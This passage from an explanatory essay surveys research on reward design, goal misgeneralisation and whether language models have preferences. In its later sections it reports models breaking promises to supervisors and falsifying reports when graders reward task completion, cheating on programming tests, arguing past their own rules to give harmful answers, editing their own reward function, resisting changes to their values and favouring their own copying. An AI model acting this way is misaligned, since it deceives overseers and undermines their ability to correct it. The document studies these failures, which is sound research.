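| Task and drives from random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
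| Task and drives from evolutionary search | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Task and hand-designed drives | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

The evolved drives helped a great deal on the unseen task, where agents rewarded only for the task learned almost nothing. But agents with evolved drives solved it in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 for agents with hand-designed drives. Metoyer had set the hand-designed drives to respond only to keys and the locked door on this task, which gave them an advantage. On the second training task, they responded to any object and any door, and did much worse than the evolved drives. Responding only to the events that mattered was probably more useful than having well-tuned drives, though the two versions also differed in how their needs grew back.

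The evolved drives reward an agent for the first thing it picks up, the first thing it drops and the first door it opens in each attempt, and after that only for new views. This suits tasks with one key and one door. Metoyer's untested explanation is that, in the unseen task, the agent may get its only door reward for opening the door to the side room, and so get none for opening the locked door.

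The evolutionary search may not have contributed much. On the training tasks, its winner was not detectably better than the winner of the random search. Metoyer suggests that success depended mostly on getting four yes-or-no choices right: to reward picking things up, to reward opening things, and not to let either need grow back. One random draw in sixteen would get all four right. The hardest part was choosing events relevant to keys and doors, which Metoyer had done before the search began.

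### The reset action

Metoyer then trained new agents with the evolved drives on the first task and gave them an action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. The average success rate fell from 0.829 without this action to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4.

The size of the temptation follows from the drives. Each need starts at 0.5 and counts as its weight times its square, so the starting drive is

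0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

Pressing the reset on the first step earns all of this at once, which is the most reward the drives can give in one attempt. Agents without the reset already earned 0.59 on average, so the reset added little reward. It mattered because agents no longer had to touch a key or a door to earn the reward, and the drives had been useful only because they led agents to keys and doors.

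Late in training, these agents pressed the reset on about 8% of steps, compared with the 14% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their overall behaviour stayed close to random, so they seem to have lost their guidance without becoming fixated on the reset. The drives may also have made performance worse, since agents with no drives had a success rate of 0.286 on the same task. That comparison used separate sets of runs, and Metoyer had not registered it as a test.

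The search could not have protected the agents from the reset, because no candidate encountered a reset during the search. Similarly, selection could not have protected animals from sweeteners, which were absent while their taste for sweet things was evolving. Metoyer recommends that the worlds used for the search include any shortcuts designers can foresee, but this does not cover shortcuts that nobody foresees.

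### Reward programs written by language models

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, gave the outer loop far more freedom. In their system, each reward function is a computer program, and language models write the new ones. The system keeps a population of pairs, each made up of a reward program and a policy trained on it. One generation runs as follows:

1. The system trains a new policy on each new reward program.
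2. It scores every policy under every reward program in the population.
3. A pair survives if no other policy does better on its reward program and if its own policy beats random behaviour.
4. One language model, the *Planner*, studies the scores, picks up to three surviving programs as parents for each new one, and describes in words how the new one should differ.
5. A second language model, the *Mutator*, turns the description into code, which the system checks before using it.

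The survival rule can remove a goal even when the policy trained on it has learned it well. Suppose one program rewards putting cards in ascending order, and the policy trained on it scores 0.90. If a policy trained to solve number puzzles scores 0.95 on the same program, the rule removes the sorting program and its policy. In one run, a policy that was good at arithmetic similarly displaced several specialists, and the population became less varied. The Planner then requested new kinds of puzzle, and variety recovered.

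Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on a card game without rules and on three simulated bodies: a pole balancing on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called Cheetah. Nobody specified what the agents should learn to do. Cheetah policies learned to crawl, to jump on the spot and, after the Planner generated a request for a "Smooth Retro Runner", to gallop backwards.

The measure of diversity compares the policies' patterns of scores across all the reward programs. It is 0 if all the policies do well and badly on the same programs, and 1 if they succeed on entirely different ones. In the final generation, it averaged 0.38 for the full system. It averaged 0.22 without the Planner, when the Mutator only altered surviving programs, and 0.16 when the language model wrote each program without parents. The full system's policies were also about as good at their own goals as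 those of the better alternative.

These figures need care because each method's policies were measured against reward programs generated by that same method, so a population could look diverse just because its programs happened to separate its policies well. Bolouri and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on ten new card tasks, which they had fixed before the evolution began. They froze 15 policies from each method and trained a further policy to choose which of the 15 to use at each moment. They then compared the results with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 rounds.

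After 10,000 rounds of practice at choosing, the policies from the full system won 62% of these comparisons. Those from the version without the Planner won 53%, and those from programs written afresh won 47%. An agent that had pursued many goals of no obvious use therefore had skills it could use later, as the young crow might in a drought. The evidence comes from three runs on one card game, and the results don't include the computing used to evolve the policies.

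In the card game, Gemini 4 Argon produced a population 62% more diverse than Gemini 3.5 Flash did, and more than twice as diverse as the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. This suggests that much of the variety comes from the language model. For example, a model could take the idea of a backward gallop from human writing, and selection then tested whether a policy could learn it.

### What the searches leave out

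A policy survives in Habitats if it can master its goal better than its rivals can, whether or not the goal is useful. Even where meals count towards fitness, the agent does not need them to survive, and the boxes agent lives for 20,000 steps whether it eats or not. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nature gives organisms no reward function, and that evolution must have produced their preferences in some other way. He proposes experiments with limited energy, so that an agent cannot settle into a habit that satisfies its curiosity but uses up its energy. Bailey's creatures already face such a limit, since they starve if they neglect food.

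The amount of computation required is a more practical obstacle. The outer loop gets almost no information about a reward function until an agent has spent a lifetime learning from it. Metoyer's search used 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, or roughly three billion steps in total, to choose twelve numbers for agents in small grid worlds. If each agent took a thousand times as long to train, the same search would require a thousand times as much computation. Evolution could search this way because vast numbers of animals lived at the same time, over millions of years.

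The agents' motivation is also simpler than people's. Those that learn estimates of future reward can rank their options, so they have something like preferences, but none can examine its reward function and object to it. The agents with the reset action could not judge that emptying their needs by pressing a button was a poor substitute for opening the door. A search could in principle favour agents with such standards, but only in a world where the standards improved the score.

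## What evolution suggests about the goals that training produces

Training a language model also means keeping whatever raises a score, and developers cannot simply read off what goals the model ends up with. Some researchers treat human evolution as a warning about the result. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection kept or discarded genes according to how many descendants their bearers left. What those bearers wanted mattered only through its effect on that number.
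2. This process produced people who can plan far ahead, but who plan for food, sex, friendship and rank, and hardly ever for copies of their genes.
3. When conditions changed, people used their intelligence to get what they wanted in ways that do nothing for reproduction. Contraception is the usual example.
4. Training also changes a system according to its results, whatever goals inside the system led to them.
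5. A trained system may therefore pursue something other than its training target, and the difference may show only in conditions that training left out.

The human example is enough to show that selecting by results can produce a planner whose goals differ from the selection criterion. To conclude that training probably does this too, we would also need to show that it resembles evolution in whatever respect caused the human outcome.

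### A modest version and a strong one

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used the analogy with evolution to support the modest conclusion. They call the process that adjusts a system the *base optimiser*. If the resulting system itself searches through possible plans for ones that score well by an internal measure, it is a *mesa-optimiser*. Natural selection is a base optimiser, and a human brain is a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap is neither, because it keeps water in without searching for anything. Like Sloman, Hubinger and colleagues look for goals in an agent's mechanism and not only in its behaviour.

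Hubinger and colleagues give an example similar to the simulated mouse that learned to find yellow cheese. An agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red, and in a new maze with blue doors it might go to red objects instead. They distinguish *outer alignment*, making the reward match what the designers want, from *inner alignment*, making the agent's own goal match the reward. Designers who want the agent to reach doors, and reward it for that, have achieved outer alignment but perhaps not inner alignment. The problem is harder to detect in an agent that understands the training target and pursues it only as a means to some other goal, because such an agent could behave perfectly for as long as training lasted.

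They put little weight on evolution itself. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say it would not survive intense scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect advanced AI systems to end up with goals that have little to do with what their makers wanted, with fatal results for humanity. In *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, they respond to the objection that many people do want children. They note that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas someone who wanted to spread his genes would pay the bank. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules and makes the child immune to every illness. They think most parents would be thrilled, even though the treatment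 would end their genetic line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if AI systems care about kindness only as people care about fitness, those systems will eventually invent something that is to kindness what birth control is to reproduction.

The imagined treatment supports the second premise well, because parents who accepted it would lose nothing they cared about. It supports the prediction about AI much more weakly, because how far a system's goals end up from the target depends on how the process shaped them, and the human case is only one example from one process.

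### Objections to the human example

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success in terms of reproduction, since it led to far more people. If intelligent species tended to abandon reproduction, there should be traces of some that became intelligent and then died out, and nobody has found any. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the link between human wants and reproduction has weakened only recently, and that technology will weaken it further. Births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023. Both sides can be right, because a goal can serve a training target for a long time and then stop serving it. The paper's objection still counts against the idea that proxies fail as soon as a creature becomes intelligent.

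According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the argument is wrong about what people were selected for. Selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sex, and fitness only measures how strongly it favoured them. People still like sex, so they still do what selection favoured in their ancestors, and by analogy AI systems should mostly do what training favoured. This correction is fair, but training can favour something other than what developers want. A system trained on raters' approval can do exactly what training favoured and still not give developers the truth they wanted.

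Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the fourth premise. Evolution changed the genes slightly once per generation. Between those changes, each brain made about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, at two per second, and death then wiped out nearly everything it had learned. AI developers instead run one long learning process that adjusts the system's weights directly, which resembles what happens in a single brain. Pope concludes that the human case is not an example of training a system in one environment and then using it in another. A woman who grew up among supermarkets acquired her tastes there, and her distant ancestors were, in his terms, a different training run.

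Pope is right that people keep learning, but their inborn rewards, such as the pleasure of sweet things, have stayed much the same. The woman has learned to want what those rewards favor, so the gap is between the rewards and fitness. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of outer alignment, although people usually cite evolution as a warning about inner alignment. The example is still relevant to developers, who also choose rewards that stand in for what they want. One weakness in Pope's comparison is that developers often release models with fixed weights, which can meet conditions that their training left out and have no chance to learn from them.

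Another proposal, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, revises Yudkowsky and Soares's argument by comparing training to the work of a breeder. Unlike natural selection, breeders choose animals for traits they want, and dogs did become friendly to people. But breeders can also get traits they didn't choose. Those who selected dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

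Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution, but think the difference makes matters worse. Their essay *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes and has to build an entire brain. Selection therefore favoured simple solutions, and a simple way to make people seem like good friends is to make them care about their friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly, so a system can store a vast range of friendly remarks without feeling any friendship, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

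That last point shows that a system can imitate a motive without having it, but not that training will not produce the motive when having it would be the simpler solution. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, and comparing the size of a genome with the size of a model cannot show how strong that bias is.

### What genes can build in

Alexander Turner, who worked out some of these ideas with Pope, gave a different explanation of why people don't want fitness for its own sake. In a 2022 essay on values and the genome, he argued that genes cannot specify such a desire directly. A child has to learn the concept of a grandchild, and the connections that encode it differ from one brain to the next, so genes have no fixed place to attach a desire for grandchildren. They can much more easily make the taste of sugar pleasant. If he is right,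 the human case provides less evidence about selection by results in general, because evolution had no way to make people want fitness itself. A language model, however, has already formed a concept of honesty from its training text by the time developers start to reward honesty, so the reward could strengthen a concern with honesty itself.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposed a model of how the brain gets around the same problem. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two parts. A *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing useful about the world and learns within a lifetime. A *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists largely of circuits that the genes specify, including those for thirst, pain and other inborn reactions. It also supplies the rewards from which the rest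 of the brain learns.

The steering subsystem has no concept of a lemon, yet the thought of one can make a person's mouth water. Byrnes's model explains this in four steps:

1. Lemon juice touches the tongue, and an inborn circuit produces saliva.
2. A predictor receives signals from the cortex and learns which patterns of activity come just before the saliva.
3. Later, the person merely thinks of a lemon. The cortex produces a similar pattern, and the predictor forecasts saliva.
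4. The steering subsystem receives this forecast and releases saliva in advance.

Byrnes thinks that similar predictors connect plans, places and people to inborn reactions such as fear and affection. A person's wants then depend on both her inborn circuits and what she has learned. This is similar to how Pugh derived secondary values from primary ones.

The designer of an AI system built on this pattern would write the steering subsystem by hand. The system would develop its own particular wants as it learned, and the designer could influence them only through the built-in reactions and the system's experience. Copying the brain's learning methods would therefore not be enough to reproduce human kindness. Byrnes recommends finding out which inborn circuits produce compassion and other social motives, so that designers can decide what to build in.

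This is a sensible research plan, but genes also shape the wiring of the cortex, so the division may be less clean than Byrnes's plan requires, and nobody has yet found a circuit that explains compassion. His advice is also limited to systems that learn mainly from reward. Language models first learn by predicting human text, which gives them patterns of human motivation without any equivalent of the circuits that produce those patterns in people.

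### From a coin to 276 mazes

Since 2022, researchers have been able to study the problem in AI systems themselves. In one early experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a computer game level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the right, often passing it. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes it as a case where the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, even though the reward in training was correct.

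The coin experiment showed that such failures happen. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether they could be predicted. They trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal each, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to find one object and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of objects from four colours and six shapes, including a colour and two shapes that had never been part of any agent's goal.

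Nothing in training required the agents to behave consistently in these tests. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted its choices with the formula

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is higher by 1, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. By this measure, the agents had fairly orderly preferences among things they had never had to compare during training.

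These preferences depended on the whole history of training. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted the agent most. After training on the second goal, the agent kept some preference for features of the first, even when the second goal did not share them. If both goals were red, the agent came to value red more, but valued the shape of the second goal less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

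The results support neither the idea that a system simply takes on its latest training target nor the idea that it ends up with arbitrary goals. They are also a reason to be cautious about calling a learned goal "wrong". An agent trained only on red crosses gets no information about whether colour or shape matters, so if it later prefers a red ring to a black cross, it has resolved an ambiguity that its designers left open.

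Designers can reduce such ambiguity by training on cases where the candidate goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways to do this in grid worlds. The usual method draws environments at random and improves average performance, so rare cases that distinguish the goals have little influence. The alternative concentrates on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, because an agent with the wrong goal tends to do badly there. It was more robust, though it did not always find the best policy. Like Metoyer's search, it can only help with situations the training environments can produce.

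### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent could also come to want the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that people wrongly treat this as true by definition. Reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward after eating pizza, the computations that led it to the pizza become stronger, and these may not include any thought about reward. He called an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward, and he predicted that training would not normally produce one. He later limited this prediction to methods that adjust the agent's policy directly, without using a model of the world for planning.

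Turner defended the prediction in a later essay on TurnTrout, his website. He agrees that language models often cheat, for example by writing code that contains the answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. But he considers doing a task in an unintended way different from wanting a high reward. He cites an experiment by Anthropic that gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

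He has dropped one of his original arguments, that an agent would learn to care about other things before it learned what reward was, as children do. A language model learns about reward and graders from text before it receives its first reward, so training with rewards can strengthen thoughts about them from the start.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happens. They worked with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using versions saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its users behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The experimenters therefore had to separate the two, which they did as follows:

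1. They wrote thousands of realistic documents stating, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that stated the reverse.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that did not mention the preferences.
4. They measured how much more often the first copy used single quotation marks than the second.

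The two parties had to have opposite preferences because, in early trials with only one party, models guessed that the others would want the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the task, since a capable model may suspect a test. In related work, OpenAI found reasoning about evaluations so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated.

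Later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 sets of tasks. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little over training.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced the harmless question of coding style with a choice about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

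| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Two other models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader more than the original models did. The average difference in coding style rose from 33 points to 86 in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

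The method is not perfectly neutral. When the researchers applied it to a model they had trained to please users, it wrongly indicated a slight preference for the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute the error to weak training of that model, which is plausible. Still, the error makes the trend over o3's training better evidence than any single figure, though that trend was also weak or uncertain on some tasks.

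These findings count somewhat against Turner. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, it kept its promise 91% of the time and so left the task unfinished. That looks like choosing reward over completing the task. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler case in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray note indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But Turner's published prediction also requires the system to interfere with the reward signal itself, which did not happen here. The experiment also cannot show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

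The results also fit the evolutionary analogy badly. The analogy predicts a system that pursues a proxy and ignores the measure it was selected on. A model that follows its grader pursues something very close to that measure but neglects the intention behind the measure. No human ancestor could have done the equivalent, because none of them knew about natural selection.

### Rules first, rewards later

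Developers often try to give a model good standards before or alongside training that rewards results. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when the standards and the rewards conflict. They taught a small OpenAI model a written set of five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on an evaluation. The other two were to prefer certain cheeses and to prefer America. The original model had neither preference, so these rules made it easy to see whether the teaching had worked. Afterward the model nearly always chose the right cheese, which showed that it had.

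Further training then rewarded some copies for answering certain harmful requests, and others for cheating on programming tasks. The earlier teaching did not prevent either behavior. Halfway through the training on harmful requests, the taught models gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests, compared with 82% for a model without the teaching, but by the end the rates were about equal. A model taught every rule except the one against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not come from that rule.

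Some of the teaching survived later training. After being rewarded for cheating at programming, the taught models still cheated less than the untaught one on written tasks that did not resemble the training. After being rewarded for harmful answers, they hardly lied more than before. But the preference for America often faded. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

The clearest change was in how the models reasoned. In 92% of cases where a taught model gave a harmful answer, it first argued that its rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the untaught model. The rules still influenced the taught models' reasoning but no longer their answers. Frankfurt's unwilling addict condemns the craving he gives in to, whereas these models mostly argued that they were breaking no rule. The evidence comes from one small model, and written reasoning may not reveal what caused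 an answer. Together with the maze experiments, though, it suggests that early training has some effect in new situations but protects poorly against later rewards for the behaviour it forbids.

### When a reward pays for the means

In all these cases, we have assumed that the designers' reward, or at least their intention, was sound. But developers of language models often train the reward function too, using people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that a small error in such a reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even in an agent that pursues the reward faithfully.

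Their example has three states. An agent that is trying to make progress waits in a *common state*, where the reward is 0, and has a small chance ε of leaving at each step. It then reaches the *means*, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the *end*, which gives a large reward M, and afterwards it returns to the common state. It can also stay at the means for any number of steps, with a reward of −1 at each step.

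Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. In general, the best average is

ε(M − 1) ÷ (1 + 2ε)

Now suppose the learned reward is correct for the common state and the end, but is 1 instead of −1 for the means. Under this learned reward, moving on yields 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means yields 1 per step. The agent therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. It would stay even if the learned reward for the means were only 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the end.

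People's choices can lead to this error because people look ahead. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes the taste will cook her more vegetables, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream. The same error occurs when an observer compares two short clips of the agent, one ending at the means and the other in the common state. The observer prefers the first because it leaves the agent one step away from a reward of 20. The standard method assumes the observer compared only the rewards inside the clips, so it concludes that being at the means is rewarding.

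She responded to the value function, which includes the rewards still to come. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the method has unlimited data, the learned reward will differ from the value function only by a constant. The table shows the calculation for the example, with value counted from the common state.

| | Common state | Means | End |
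|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| 90% reward and 10% value | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

The bottom row is very close to the learned reward that trapped the agent. With these numbers, a mixture containing only about 6% value is enough to keep the agent at the means. The general theorem is that for any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, the agent stays at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

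This proof is about a three-state world, and real learned rewards won't be exact mixtures of this kind. When people compare longer clips, the clips also contain more of the true rewards, so the method no longer learns only value. But according to Marklund and colleagues, a setting is risky when the end is highly rewarding but can't be reached often, and the means is easy to stay at but gives less reward than average. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key that completes the level. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist in the same position. It receives reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and would receive no more once the patient was cured.

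Evolution also gave animals rewards for means, and thirst shows one way to keep an agent from getting stuck on a means. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a drink is rewarding only while it reduces a shortage, so a bird that stays at the pool soon gets no more reward from drinking. The learned reward in the example never declines, so the agent gets as much reward for its thousandth step at the means as for its first.

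## Whether language models have preferences of their own

Unlike a thirsty bird, a language model has no body to keep in balance and did not evolve from ancestors that needed water. But it learned to write from text in which people ask for water, complain about dull jobs and argue over whom to save. If someone asks it to choose between two outcomes, it will usually choose one. It may do so because something in it ranks the outcomes, or it may just be continuing the text as a person with preferences would.

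### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Each prompt presented two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions in both orders to estimate how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the formula

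P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y*, for example, and each variance is ½, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predict the rest, a single ranking describes the model well.

This worked better for larger models. A model that chose at random between each pair would choose in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1%. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

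Some of the rankings were disturbing. The utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to future changes in their values. Some models favoured outcomes in which AI systems like themselves multiply, although their training did not reward them for making copies of themselves.

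The exchange rates between lives in different countries look more dramatic than the choices they are calculated from. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, in which the utility of saving N lives is *a* ln N + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference in *b*. A difference of 2.3*a* therefore gives a rate of ten to one, and a small error in *b* changes the rate a lot.

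### How much the question matters

If a model can only answer "A" or "B", its answers cannot show that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also adds the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Khan and colleagues also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries.

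The order of the options can matter even more. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50 trials when no option was better than the others. Mazeika and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking each question in both orders, so that a model that always picks the first option is counted as indifferent. Changing the labels seems to matter less. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), most of the 30 models made nearly the same choices at some time horizons when the labels changed from a and b to x and y, though several model families were less stable at other horizons.

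Rewording a prompt can turn it into a different question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt about which of two names or cities the model would "put first". The model overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically, which is a sensible answer but little evidence of what it likes.

The effect of the task a model is doing when it chooses is harder to explain away. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, largely because the models consistently put saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between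 at least two contexts. The ratio between the utilities of two outcomes was typically 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, but such ratios are unstable when a utility is close to zero, so the changes in rank are better evidence.

In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts. It was the model most sensitive to context, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. The most capable models may therefore be consistent within one kind of prompt but still change their rankings between tasks. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its estimate of what the user expects. A person might also argue differently in a school essay than on Reddit without changing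 her mind.

### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain models' inconsistent choices. If a model with such a ranking chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven models broke this rule far more often than noise would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

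Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings, which it may have absorbed from different people's writing. Suppose that it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent.

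On the car dilemmas, the fitted number of rankings was about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 for human respondents and 1 for Gemma 4 31B. However, it also took about 4.9 rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities had more people. That is a question of fact, so the extra rankings probably come from different ways of guessing, and some of the extra rankings in the moral dilemmas may too.

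### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, start on the tasks they chose, because choices between imaginary outcomes have no consequences for a model. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius, or writing 40 or 80 crossword clues. They generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the amount of text was the same. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models.

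Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite questions invited the kind of text models write when they are free to write anything, which is usually contemplative and often about memory or attention. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure".

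The order of the options also affected these choices. When two questions were equally attractive, six of the 20 models would pick the one in a particular position at least 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues corrected for this bias when they estimated preferences, but not when they counted circular choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. More capable models made fewer circular choices between questions. On professional tasks, a similar trend mostly disappeared once the researchers excluded the models with a strong position bias.

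Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are *emergent*, meaning that training did not aim at them. The aversion to tedium is a good candidate, since developers want models to do dull work. The leisure result is less convincing, because language models generated the leisure questions and people wrote most of the others. The models may have been responding to the writing style, and they generally preferred well-written questions.

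The preferences may also come from human writing, in which few people enjoy repetitive tasks like converting eighty temperatures. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the models from before they were trained as assistants. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that models absorb implicit human values from their training text, and that these values influence every step of an answer. If so, a model could have picked up evolved human tastes from text without having the needs that produced them.

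### Whether liking an outcome makes a model try harder

A thirsty animal will work for water. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models will likewise work for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the entries without information about which outcome was at stake.

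| What the prompt contained | Compared with | How often its entry won |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome | An outcome ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" as a description of the model | "Skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt told them to, but not detectably better when their work would lead to an outcome they favoured. They wrote worse for harmful causes, so the outcome could affect their work, though training against helping such causes may explain this. Most of the other outcomes concerned whose lives the money would save. A runner may prefer one charity to another without running any faster for it, so the experiment does not rule out that the rankings reflect real preferences. It does show that a ranking that predicts a model's answers almost perfectly may be a poor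 guide to its motivation. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused.

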